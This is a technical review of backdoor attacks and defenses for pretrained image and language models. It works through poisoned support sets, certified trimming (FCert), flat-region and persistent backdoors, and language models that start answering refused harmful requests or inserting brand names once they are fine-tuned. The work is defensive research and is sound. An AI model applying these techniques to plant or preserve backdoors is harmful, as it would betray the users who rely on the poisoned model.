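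| Method | Tested by | BadNets patch | Blended | WaNet | TrojVQA | BadCLIP | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zhang and colleagues | 82.7% | 98.5% | 87.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61–63% |
| CleanCLIP | Zhang and colleagues | 23.8% | 0.3% | 11.1% | 85.6% | 89.7% | 58–59% |
| Repulsive prompt | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 62–63% |
| None | Kong and colleagues | 96.5% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 59% |
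| CleanCLIP | Kong and colleagues | 19.4% | 8.1% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 94.4% | 58–59% |
| Class-wise prompt | Kong and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58–59% |

Both prompt methods used only 16 images per class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the total was 16,000 images. Even the one-shot tests used 1,000. With one image per class, the repulsive prompt nearly eliminated the effect of the BadNets and Blended triggers, but it needed eight per class to bring BadCLIP's attack success rate below 5%. Kong and colleagues report that their method worked against BadCLIP with one image per class. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CleanCLIP used far more data, 250,000 captioned images, although these came from a general web collection rather than from the task itself.

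The test closest to a small user's situation uses about 600 images of 37 cat and dog breeds. The repulsive prompt cut the success rates of three simpler attacks from 87–100% to below 2%, and raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. The household's 25 photographs may not show which features are worth keeping.

The defense can work even when the attack's target is not among the user's classes. When Zhang and colleagues left every image of the target class out of training but included the class in the test, BadCLIP succeeded 3.4% of the time and the simpler attacks almost never did. A prompt trained on ImageNet also protected the model on two other image collections, with attack success below 3%.

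The repulsive prompt's main drawback is that it discards features the user might need later. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs of familiar objects, it cut accuracy from about 31% to 17%. A door camera repaired with daytime pictures might do badly at night for the same reason.

In both studies, the researchers planted the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a clean CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. An attacker who poisons the original training data might leave a backdoor that is harder to remove. Unlike OrthoPurify, the prompt methods could at least be tried against such a backdoor.

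OrthoPurify is also the main recent alternative for CLIP when the original weights are available. In one test with a BadNets patch, it lowered attack success from 95.3% to 0% and left accuracy at about 71%. Three of its designers also developed the repulsive prompt, but they don't compare the two methods.

### Flagging triggered text without changing the model

In text, a trigger is often a rare word or an odd sentence, and hiding part of it can disable it. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses this to detect queries that contain a trigger, without changing the model's weights. The method, masking-differential prompting (MDP), works with language models that fill in a missing word. To classify a film review, the user adds "the movie is ___" and checks whether the model rates a word like "great" or one like "terrible" as more likely.

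The few labelled examples serve as reference points. For each one, MDP stores the probability the model gives to every word in its vocabulary for the blank. It then calculates these probabilities for a new query and lists their distance from those of each example. Finally, it hides a random word of the query and calculates the list again.

MDP hides different words of the query in turn and checks whether the reference points keep their order from nearest to farthest. It measures this with Kendall's rank coefficient, which ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and flags the query if the coefficient varies too much.

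Suppose a review has ten words, one of which is the trigger. Hiding any of the other nine leaves the order unchanged, so the coefficient is 1. Hiding the trigger restores the review's original meaning and, in the extreme case, reverses the order, giving −1. The standard deviation of these ten values is then 0.6. For a clean review in which no single word matters that much, it would be close to zero.

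This puts the attacker in a difficult position, because the more completely a trigger controls the answer, the more the answer changes when the trigger is hidden. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified model with a single reference point and one trigger word in a text of n words. To avoid detection, the attacker must keep the difference between the two cases below

nγ / √(n − 1)

where γ is the threshold for flagging a query. The limit is about 3.3γ for 10 words and 10γ for 100, so a long text gives the attacker more room. The tests used short sentences, averaging 10 to 24 words.

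With 16 examples per class and a threshold meant to flag about 5% of clean sentences, MDP missed between 0% and 10.9% of triggered sentences across five attacks and five datasets. In the paper's table, MDP has the lowest miss rate in all but three cases, although the paper claims it has the lowest in every case. In those three, ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a sentence less natural, missed fewer triggered sentences. ONION was far worse in other cases, missing up to 81%.

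MDP's accuracy depends mostly on the reference points. When the researchers did without them and measured only how much the model's confidence varied, the miss rate rose above 50% for every attack on film reviews from the MR dataset. The kind of prompt also matters. The main tests used learned prompts, which the researchers had trained to give steady answers when words were hidden. With prompts made of ordinary words, the miss rate was as high as 38%.

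MDP can't damage the model's accuracy, but it flags about one clean sentence in 20 and needs several passes through the model for each query. The tests covered only RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards, and triggers made of particular words or sentences. A trigger based on writing style would probably be harder to catch, because hiding one word doesn't remove it.

### Correct examples in the prompt or in training

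People who can reach a language model only over the internet can't change its weights or inspect its word probabilities in detail, but they can put correctly labelled examples in front of each query. Researchers call these examples defensive demonstrations when they are meant to counter a backdoor. The model is supposed to follow the pattern in the examples and give less weight to the planted rule.

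Clean demonstrations don't repair the model permanently, so the backdoor returns at full strength once they are removed. They also contain no trigger, so they have the same limitation as clean fine-tuning. They may outweigh the planted rule on some queries but not others, and good answers to clean queries can't be used to tell whether they have.

A user who can train the model can correct it in far fewer steps if the corrective examples contain the trigger. In the earlier two-feature example, clean training needed about 4,000 steps to make the ordinary evidence outweigh the trigger. If the user instead trains on a triggered image with its correct label, both weights receive a large gradient because the model is confident in the wrong label. With the same step size, about 25 steps are enough to lower the trigger's weight from 6 to 4 and raise the weight on the ordinary evidence from 2 to 4.

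A claim that a little "clean" training removes a language model's backdoor could therefore refer to training on triggered prompts with correct answers or to training on ordinary examples. The first method is very effective, but it requires knowing the trigger. Users who don't know the trigger have only ordinary examples, and Yang and colleagues' results on LLaVA show that 1,000 of those may achieve little.

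More data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of CLIP on captioned web images, and the BadCLIP attack still worked 92.5% of the time. Training the whole image encoder on labelled ImageNet pictures lowered that to 10.1%, but the model could then recognise only a fixed list of classes. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that a retriever, a model that finds documents for a language model, kept its backdoor after brief corrective training on clean examples and a decoy trigger.

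Detection could supply the examples that ordinary clean data lack. If MDP flags a sentence, the user can check which word changed the answer when it was hidden, add that word to a few of their own labelled sentences and train on those. The paper on MDP doesn't include a test of this. A false alarm would only teach the model to ignore a harmless word, which would do little harm unless the task depends on that word.

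## What can be done when the support set itself is poisoned?

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor only if the user's examples are cleaner than the model. If an attacker has altered the support set, fine-tuning teaches the model the attacker's rule, and longer training reinforces it.

In the two-feature classifier, a single poisoned image can install a backdoor. Suppose the household starts with a sound model whose weights are 2 for the ordinary evidence and 0 for the trigger. A triggered image of something else, (−1, 1), scores −2, so the model classifies it correctly. If the support set includes that image with the target's label, the model's confident prediction contradicts the label, so the gradient is large. With a step size of 0.1, about 15 steps on this one image bring both weights to roughly 1, and any further training makes the model label it as the target. The clean examples can't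 lower the trigger's weight, but they keep the ordinary evidence strong, so the model still classifies ordinary images correctly and the user notices nothing.

A mislabeled photograph is easy to catch in a set of 25, but an attack is much harder to catch when every label is correct and every photograph looks normal.

### Altering every example slightly

Liu and colleagues first tried seven existing attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet. Most did poorly. In the features of a model pretrained on clean data, a triggered image usually lies close to the same image without the trigger, and a few examples aren't enough to teach the model the difference. With little poison, the model didn't respond to the trigger, and adding more made it less accurate on ordinary images.

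The table gives selected results. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate, and the second is clean accuracy on the user's new classes.

| Support set | Baseline++ | MAML | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.2% / 71.4% | 18.1% / 65.2% | 17.3% / 69.9% |
| BadNets patch, wrong labels | 36.2% / 64.4% | 50.4% / 53.6% | 20.6% / 49.9% |
| Refool (fake reflections), wrong labels | 69.8% / 65.3% | 50.4% / 54.1% | 17.1% / 51.1% |
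| TUAP (visible pattern), correct labels | 34.8% / 64.9% | 77.1% / 58.6% | not applicable |
| Every image altered imperceptibly, correct labels | 89.1% / 65.5% | 81.2% / 63.6% | 60.1% / 61.6% |

Two of the older attacks did nearly as well on one learner each, Refool on Baseline++ and TUAP on MAML. But a person looking through the photographs would probably notice wrong labels or a repeated pattern. The attack in the last row, which Liu and colleagues designed, has neither. It changes all 25 images by amounts too small to see, and the trigger never appears in the support set, only later as a small patch on a query.

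A two-feature example shows how this can work. Suppose Ana's photographs lie at (1, 0) and Ben's at (−1, 0), and the patch moves any face to (0, 3). With clean examples, that point is equally far from both sets of photographs. If slight changes to the photographs move Ana's to (1, 0.5) and Ben's to (−1, −0.5), the squared distance from the patched face is 7.25 to Ana's and 13.25 to Ben's, so a prototypical network classifies the face as Ana. An ordinary picture of Ben at (−1, 0) is still much closer to Ben's photographs, so clean accuracy barely changes.

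In the sketch, shifting only Ben's photographs would also make the patch favour Ana. This matches the experiments on Baseline++, where altering only the target's images gave an attack success rate of 54.0%, while altering only those of the other four classes gave 73.8%. A household that checks only the photographs of the resident it worries about could therefore miss most of the attack.

The attack doesn't need many examples either. It still succeeded 77.1% of the time with a single image per class. Better pretrained models gave no protection. On four CLIP image encoders, the success rate was between 81.8% and 99.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner separation between classes in CLIP's features.

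#### Fine-tuning afterwards, or starting again

Fine-tuning the adapted model on clean examples removed little of this backdoor. After ten passes over the original, unaltered images, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. With a new set of clean images from another dataset, the success rate fell sharply after the first pass but was still 77.5% after ten. This backdoor is probably hard to remove for the same reason inherited ones are.

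But someone who obtains clean photographs can go back to the received model, which is still sound, and adapt it again. This removes the planted link between the patch and the target, but the patch may still cause errors because the attacker chose it to move any image far from its usual place. In the sketch, a patched face still lands at (0, 3) when the examples are clean, and small differences in lighting decide which resident is nearest. Over many tasks, the model would identify the patched face as the target about one time in five, but in a single household it could do so nearly always or almost never.

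#### The attacker has to know the model

These results depend on the attacker having the same pretrained model as the victim. When Liu and colleagues prepared the images for one feature extractor and the victim used another, the attack's success rate fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Preparing the images for several extractors at once raised the rate to just over 40%.

An unusual feature extractor therefore offers some protection, but many users choose the same few popular models, which an attacker can guess. A user could also adapt two unrelated extractors to the same photographs and look closely at any query on which they disagree. Liu and colleagues don't test this, and two moderately accurate models would also disagree on many ordinary images.

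### Altering examples to spoil accuracy

A poisoned support set can also sharply lower a model's accuracy without planting a backdoor. Oldewage and colleagues attacked Simple CNAPs, a few-shot learner that uses a second network to adjust its feature extractor. They altered one in five support examples in each class, too slightly for a person to see. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet tasks and from 64.6% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 tasks.

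The images did so much damage because the attacker had designed them together, working backwards through the learner's adaptation. When Oldewage and colleagues instead put ordinary evasion images, each made to fool an already adapted model, in the support set, accuracy on the ImageNet tasks fell only to 42.8%.

This attack also worked badly on a model the attacker had not studied. With half of the support set altered, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model the attacker had studied, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on the same kind of learner with a different feature extractor. On that second model, the jointly designed images were no more effective than ordinary evasion images, which take less computation to make.

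A household would soon notice the errors but might blame poor photographs or a mediocre model, and it still couldn't tell which pictures to replace.

### Finding altered examples

Tan and colleagues found that when an attacker has altered all five photographs of Ana, hiding one and checking whether the model recognises her in it from the other four doesn't reveal the attack. The altered images resembled each other more than clean ones did. One learner, CAN, recognised a hidden mini-ImageNet image from the other four 78.3% of the time when all five were clean and 100% of the time when all five were altered.

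The filter they propose uses the fact that such alterations are fragile. It splits one class's five images into four references and one test image, and records the scores the model gives the test image. It then passes the four references through a process that removes faint detail, records the scores again and adds up the changes:

U = ‖h(r(S), q) − h(S, q)‖₁

Here S is the four references, q is the test image, r is the process that removes detail, and h is the model's scores. If U exceeds a threshold, the filter flags the whole class.

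Suppose Ana's clean photographs give the hidden photograph scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 0 for the five residents. After processing, the scores are 4.7, 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.1, so U, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.6. An altered set might start with scores of 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Processing destroys the alterations that made the reference photographs so alike, so the scores become 3, 4, 1, 1 and 0, and U is 12.

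For r, Tan and colleagues mainly used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They trained it on clean images from other classes to preserve both the picture and its features. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered set scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. With all five images altered, the autoencoder's AUROC was between 0.942 and 0.999 against the two strongest attacks, across three learners and two image collections. Median smoothing, which needs no training, had an AUROC between 0.899 and 0.998 in the same tests, so a household could start with that.

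The filter was less reliable when the attacker had altered only one of the five images. If the altered image is the hidden one, nothing processes it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over several splits, and note that altering one image also did less harm.

The household can't work out where to set the threshold from a high AUROC alone. It could estimate a threshold by running the filter on many five-photograph sets from a public face collection, though pictures from its own camera might score differently.

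The filter might also detect the hidden backdoor of Liu and colleagues, whose alterations are about as faint as the ones in these tests. But that backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy mostly intact, so the features and scores may change less when smoothing removes the alterations. Neither paper tests the filter against this backdoor, and Tan and colleagues don't test an attacker who prepares for the filter. The filter would probably miss a conspicuous patch, which survives smoothing, but a person would see the patch.

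#### Choosing the cleanest examples from a large set

With a large training set, a defender can try to pick out trustworthy examples and ignore the rest. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) starts with a backdoored model and its poisoned training data, and keeps the images in each class on which the model has the smallest error. It uses these images to cap unusually high values inside the network and to retrain the final layer. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, this lowered the success rates of three attacks from above 93% to below 9%. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points.

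A small error on an image is weak evidence that the image is clean, since a backdoored model also makes small errors on the triggered images it has learned. The method can partly avoid this problem because it keeps only 2,500 of 50,000 images, or 5%. When Xu and colleagues tried keeping more, the results eventually got worse, probably because more poisoned images were included. Keeping 5% of a household's 25 photographs would leave about one.

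### Limiting what each example can do

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) limits how far poisoned examples can change the answer, whatever the attacker does to them, without trying to identify them. It is designed for users who classify images or texts with the fixed features of a large pretrained model.

Where a prototypical network averages a class's features, FCert works with distances. For each class c, it measures the distance from the query to each of the K examples and sorts the distances from smallest to largest, d₁ to d_K. It then drops the K′ smallest and the K′ largest and averages the rest:

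R_c = (d_{K′+1} + … + d_{K−K′}) / (K − 2K′)

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest R_c. The user can set K′ to any whole number up to (K − 1)/2. With five examples, K′ = 1 averages the middle three distances and K′ = 2 keeps only the median.

Suppose the query is a new picture of Ana, and her five photographs are at distances 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05. The average is 0.95. Ben's clean photographs are at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but an attacker has altered the fifth so that it lies at only 0.1. Ben's plain average is

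(0.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.86

which beats Ana's 0.95, so a classifier that compared plain averages would name Ben. With K′ = 1, FCert drops Ben's 0.1 and 1.2 and averages the other three, which gives 1.0. Ana's trimmed average is still 0.95, so FCert names Ana.

#### The guarantee

Classifying a query correctly under one attack proves little, since another attack might succeed. FCert therefore also calculates the worst an attacker could do to that query by altering up to T support examples in each class.

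To make Ana look as far away as possible, the attacker's best move is to replace her nearest photographs with ones at least as far away as her farthest. The remaining distances then each move T places down the order, and the trimmed average becomes

(d_{K′+1+T} + … + d_{K−K′+T}) / (K − 2K′)

Moving the replacements even farther away has no effect, because FCert drops them anyway. To make Ben look as close as possible, the attacker instead replaces his farthest photographs with very close ones, which lowers every position in the sum by T. If Ana's worst result is still smaller than every other resident's best result, altering any T photographs per person cannot change the answer.

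Suppose the query is now a clearer picture, with distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to Ana's photographs and 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 to Ben's. The user sets K′ = 2, so only the median counts.

| Altered photographs of each person | Ana's largest possible median | Ben's smallest possible median | Is Ana guaranteed to beat Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
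| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | No limit | Zero | No |

If the other three residents are at least as far away as Ben, the answer is safe even when the attacker has altered two photographs of each person, ten of the 25 in all. With three of five altered, the attacker controls the median and the guarantee no longer holds. FCert tolerates at most (K − 1)/2 altered examples per class, rounded down, which means 2 of 5, 4 of 10 or 7 of 15.

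FCert can classify a query correctly without being able to guarantee the answer. In the earlier example with K′ = 1, it correctly picks Ana, but another alteration could in principle raise Ana's trimmed average to 1.0 and lower Ben's to 0.67, so the answer isn't guaranteed to stay the same.

Wang and colleagues state the guarantee for a clean support set that an attacker then poisons. A household has only the photographs it received, which may already be poisoned, but the argument also works in reverse. If no two changes per person to the received photographs could alter the camera's answer, then undoing the attacker's two changes per person couldn't alter it either, so the camera would have given the same answer with clean photographs.

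Wang and colleagues also prove that their limit is the best possible without further assumptions. For any query, an attacker who can alter one more example than FCert's guarantee covers can change the answer or at least force a tie.

#### How well it works

The tests used features from CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 on images of birds, small colour photographs and a large subset of ImageNet. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as prototypical networks and a linear classifier trained on the same features. FCert's guaranteed accuracy under attack was higher than the accuracy those two methods achieved against one particular attack. It was also higher than the accuracy guaranteed by three earlier certified methods, which rely on votes from many small classifiers or neighbouring examples and so ignore how far away each example is. The 5-way results come from only 100 queries per image collection,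 so small differences mean little.

One experiment measured accuracy against an actual attack, using 15 classes of birds with 15 images each. FCert dropped the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98.0% with no altered images, 94.0% with four in every class, 53.6% with six and zero with eight. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell sharply once the number of altered images per class exceeded five, the number of distances FCert dropped at each end.

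The calculation adds almost no running time and doesn't need access to the pretrained model's weights. Wang and colleagues also used it on newsgroup posts, with text features from Google's and OpenAI's online services, and it again did better than the alternatives.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument requires a feature extractor that doesn't change with the support set, so that altering one photograph changes only one distance. In Simple CNAPs, or any learner that fine-tunes its extractor on the support set, one altered photograph can change the features of every image, including the query. A household that fine-tunes its extractor to remove an inherited backdoor therefore loses the guarantee unless it fine-tunes on separate, trusted images.

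Wang and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model comes from a trusted supplier. Like a matching network, FCert can't correct features that are already corrupted. Trimming doesn't help, because the hat would move the man's features close to those of all five of Ana's photographs.

FCert also may not protect against a trigger on the query, even when the extractor is sound. It can guarantee that a few altered photographs won't change the label of a patched face, but only in the sense that the face gets the label clean photographs would have produced. That label may be wrong if the patch has moved the face's features far from their usual position. Wang and colleagues leave backdoors to future work for this reason, and suggest combining FCert with certified defences against evasion.

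### When every example is altered, or there is only one

Trimming works only while most of each class is clean. The hidden attack of Liu and colleagues alters every photograph, and if all five of Ana's have shifted the same way, none of the distances is unusual and the median has shifted too. Tan and colleagues' filter is more useful in this case, since it did best when the attacker had altered the whole class. A careful user could run the filter in case the attacker altered the whole class, and FCert in case the attacker altered only a minority of it.

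Neither method works with one example per class. The filter has nothing to compare the example with, and FCert can't drop a distance because it has only one. With two examples per class the filter can run, but FCert needs at least three to tolerate one alteration. Masking-differential prompting, the text defence that compares a query with a few labelled sentences, also depends on examples the user trusts.

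The remedy is to find information the attacker couldn't reach. Three photographs from three unrelated sources are safer than ten from one, because a single attacker is less likely to control most of them. For everyday classes, a user of CLIP can match queries to phrases alone, which leaves no support set to poison. That doesn't work for the household, because CLIP hasn't learned what Ana looks like. The household can instead take its own photographs, which is also the easiest defence in this area.

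In the published review of FCert, reviewers raised the concern that poisoned support sets may not be a realistic threat in many settings. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker may have no chance to poison a small set that comes from a trusted source. The danger is greater for someone collecting images of a rare disease, who can't simply take their own.

### When neither the model nor the examples are trustworthy

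A user who downloads both a model and a dataset may find that both are poisoned. If the same attacker supplied them, both can carry the same trigger, so repairing only one leaves the backdoor working. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called T-Core for a user who doesn't know whether the encoder (the pretrained feature extractor), the dataset or both are poisoned. This user has no other data and can train only a small part of the network. The paper comes from a different group than the repulsive prompt.

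Zhang and colleagues show that the usual approach, finding the poisoned examples and deleting them, works badly when the user trains only the final layers. In one test, a fifth of the images in CIFAR-10's target class were poisoned. A method that looks for separate clusters among the features found 72% of the images with a BadNets patch. After the user deleted those and retrained, the patch still worked 76% of the time, compared with 92% before. The same method found none of the images with a faint Blended trigger, because their features were mixed in with those of the clean images. Two other detectors had 1,000 clean images to work with, but one found no poisoned images and the other found less than a third.

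Deleting 72% of the poison achieved so little because the remainder was enough to teach the rule. T-Core therefore looks for a few examples that are almost certainly clean and builds outwards from them, in four steps:

1. The user trains a classifier on the whole dataset and follows each image through the network's layers. Images whose relations to their neighbours stay stable from layer to layer become the trusted seeds, a small number from each class.
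2. The model then unlearns the seeds while it continues to learn the remaining data. Clean images resemble the seeds, so the model should get worse at them too, while the trigger should keep poisoned images easy. The images with the largest errors join the trusted set.
3. Using this set, the user makes the encoder unlearn and then partly recover its skill, and sorts its channels (groups of features) into those that seem clean and those that don't.
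4. Training restarts with only the trusted images and channels, and the trusted set grows as the model improves.

T-Core sorts the examples before it changes the encoder, because the order matters when both are poisoned. The first step is the weak point because it sorts the examples using features from an encoder that may itself be infected. If a poisoned image becomes a seed, the later steps will classify similar images as trustworthy.

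Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core on five image collections, against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, and report that none of 14 existing defences matched it. They also compared its steps separately with existing methods for the same job, and report that none of those methods matched them. So far the evidence comes only from the method's designers.

T-Core needs no separate clean dataset, but it needs a large dataset to choose from. The detection rates in the CIFAR-10 test are all multiples of 0.08%, which implies at least 1,250 poisoned images, 50 times the number of photographs the household has. A class with thousands of images contains many that can serve as seeds and many more to add later. With five photographs of each resident, there are too few neighbours to compare across layers, and a single wrongly chosen photograph would make up a large part of the trusted set.

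If the household photographed its residents itself, it could skip the first two steps and use those 25 pictures to sort the encoder's channels. The problem would again be an inherited backdoor, with very few clean examples to repair it. Nobody appears to have tested whether 25 photographs are enough to tell clean channels from infected ones.

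## Which backdoors survive, and how can a user tell?

Most of the repairs so far were tested on backdoors whose attackers had not planned for them. But an attacker who publishes a model for others to adapt knows that they will fine-tune it, and can simulate the fine-tuning before release. This kind of preparation already defeated OrthoPurify at its default threshold. It also defeats FT-SAM, one of the strongest fine-tuning methods, and a user without the trigger has no direct way to tell whether the backdoor survived.

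### Backdoors in flat regions

A backdoor works when few triggered images escape the attacker's label. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights only slightly, so a backdoor that works across a wide range of nearby weight settings survives it. If that range is narrow, even a slight change moves the weights outside it and the backdoor stops working.

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, trained backdoored models to settle in a flat region of the loss landscape, partly by training them on clean data before release. They then gave the defender 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network. In NAD, a second network guides the fine-tuning.

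| Backdoor | Received model | Fine-tuning, smaller steps | Fine-tuning, larger steps | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, ordinary | 99.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| BadNets patch, flat region | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended, ordinary | 100% | 58.3% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 33.1% |
| Blended, flat region | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After any of these repairs, a third trigger, a pattern of stripes, worked less than 1% of the time in its ordinary form but at least 97% of the time in a flat region. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92% for all the flat-region models, so they would have looked normal to a user before and after the repair.

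The repairs did better on ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes of larger photographs, where the defender had about 500 images. FT-SAM lowered the flat-region Blended backdoor's success rate from 97% to 47%, and the other repairs left it between 73% and 82%, but all of these rates are too high for a security use such as a lock.

Flatness in the loss seems to protect the backdoor against FT-SAM in particular. When Pham and colleagues simulated the fine-tuning without looking for a flat region, FT-SAM cut the patch's success rate to 6%, while NAD left it at 80%. FT-SAM relies on disturbing the weights until the model makes errors, and in a flat region the same disturbance probably produces few errors to correct. Early in ordinary fine-tuning, the gradients were also much smaller than for a conventional backdoor.

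A partial random reset moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, so it might carry them off the plain. Chen and colleagues' reset predates this attack, and its effect on the attack is unknown.

### Backdoors that outlast several tasks

A user may adapt the same model repeatedly, for example each time somebody moves into the house, and this should help remove a backdoor because each new task changes the weights again. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found that three existing backdoors did fade. They planted each one in the first of five tasks made from CIFAR-10 and mapped which parts of a dog photograph most influenced the answer. At first the trigger in the corner had the most influence, but as the model learned more tasks, the dog's face did. The three attacks failed at the second, third and fourth task.

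They then designed a longer-lasting backdoor that uses the neurons most important to the first task, because later training tends to change these neurons little. In one test, their average change over later tasks was 0.05, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. An attacker who controlled the training of a single task achieved success rates of 82% to 95% across six learning methods, three image collections and two networks.

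Guo and colleagues tested two defences, adapting the attack to each. SentiNet, which looks for an image region that determines the model's answer, lowered attack success from 90% to 89.5%. I-BAU, which retrains the model to resist a disturbance that works on every image, lowered it to 88%. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 81% with SentiNet and to 79% with I-BAU.

The learning methods in these experiments were designed to prevent forgetting. Some penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, and others rehearse old examples. Both can also preserve a backdoor. The household doesn't need its camera to keep recognising the supplier's celebrities, so it can leave out these protections, which might make the backdoor fade faster. Small adaptation steps, as in Reptile, could still leave the important neurons nearly unchanged.

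It isn't clear that newer defences do any better against either attack. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences in 2025, but against five other attacks.

### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with language models. MAML looks for a starting point from which a few training steps produce a good model. The attack uses the same idea to find a starting point that behaves normally but from which a few steps produce a bad model. Fine-tuning itself triggers the bad behaviour, so nobody has to present a separate trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's data.

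In one scenario the fine-tuned model inserts a brand name into its answers, and in another it answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. The table shows how often each behavior occurred before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four harmless datasets.

| Model and behaviour | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, brand name, attacked | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
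| Phi-2, brand name, not attacked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful answers, attacked | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful answers, not attacked | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

The last row is needed for a fair comparison because harmless fine-tuning also weakens a clean model's refusals. Even so, the attack at least doubled the rate on every dataset. A third behaviour, refusing ordinary questions, was harder to activate because most training data teaches a model to answer. Its rate never exceeded 26%.

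The brand-name attack on a smaller Llama model is only partly robust to the user's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust. With their default settings, the name appeared in 44% of answers after medical training, 13% after code and 26% after mathematics. Training only a small adapter cut these rates to 9%, 0.2% and 4%. Doubling the learning rate, or dividing it by five or ten, left every rate below 5%, and plain gradient descent left them all at 0.4%. Training five times longer, however, left rates of 8% to 31%. A user who picks unusual settings gets some protection, but an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some users to choose vulnerable ones.

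The main remedy is to test the model after fine-tuning, because a clean safety report on the downloaded model is weak evidence that the fine-tuned one is safe. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a user can stop early and check for it. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the weights, or storing them at lower precision, as quick ways to bring out the behaviour before training. They ask users to report odd results on model-sharing sites, and other researchers to develop technical defences.

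These checks work because the behaviour appears on ordinary inputs. In an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues make the brand name depend on a keyword in the prompt, so a user who never types the keyword would miss the behaviour. In a comparable attack on the door camera, the received model might not respond to the hat until the user adapts it. Adding random weights, as the partial reset does, might activate such a behaviour, though nobody seems to have tried this on a few-shot image model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, notes that the evidence covers only models of up to three billion parameters and that the attack takes a lot of computing.

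### Backdoors that return after cleaning

A repair can bring attack success close to zero without removing much of what the model learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues, who had earlier developed feature shift tuning, tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They cleaned infected models with several methods, then retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images. Attack success quickly recovered, rising by about 82 points on average in models cleaned with adversarial neuron pruning and by about 85 in those cleaned with feature shift tuning.

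The retraining data included a few triggered images with the attacker's label, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor (fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning). A model that had never had the backdoor didn't learn it from the same data, so the cleaned models must have kept something that made relearning easy. Models cleaned with the real trigger and correct labels also resisted relearning, with attack success rising only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

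The two-feature example shows how a repair can be so shallow. After the partial reset and clean training, the weights were 2 for the ordinary evidence and 1.8 for the trigger, so a triggered image of something else scored −0.2 and the attack narrowly failed. If the attacker makes the trigger 20% stronger, the score becomes −2 + 1.8 × 1.2 = 0.16 and the attack works again.

Min and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Adding a faint, specially computed disturbance to triggered images raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points, without changing the cleaned model. But the attacker needs detailed knowledge of that model. When the disturbance was computed using a model cleaned by a different method, attack success averaged 32%.

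#### Measuring how deep the repair goes

To see how close the cleaned models were to the infected ones, Min and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

W₀ is the infected model and W₁ the cleaned one, so t = 1 is fully cleaned and lower values move back towards the infected model. With ordinary repairs, attack success rose back above 20% once infected weights made up more than half of the mixture. The model cleaned with the real trigger stayed safe until they made up more than 80%.

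In the two-feature example, the triggered image scores 4 on the infected model and −0.2 on the repaired one. The mixture's score is 4(1 − t) − 0.2t, which turns positive once t falls below 0.95. Moving 5% of the way back to the infected model therefore restores the attack. A repair that pushed the score to −16 would hold until t fell to 0.2.

Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, aims for this deeper kind of repair. At each step the program moves the current weights W a distance ρ towards the infected ones, calculates the gradient there and applies it to W. It minimises

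L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

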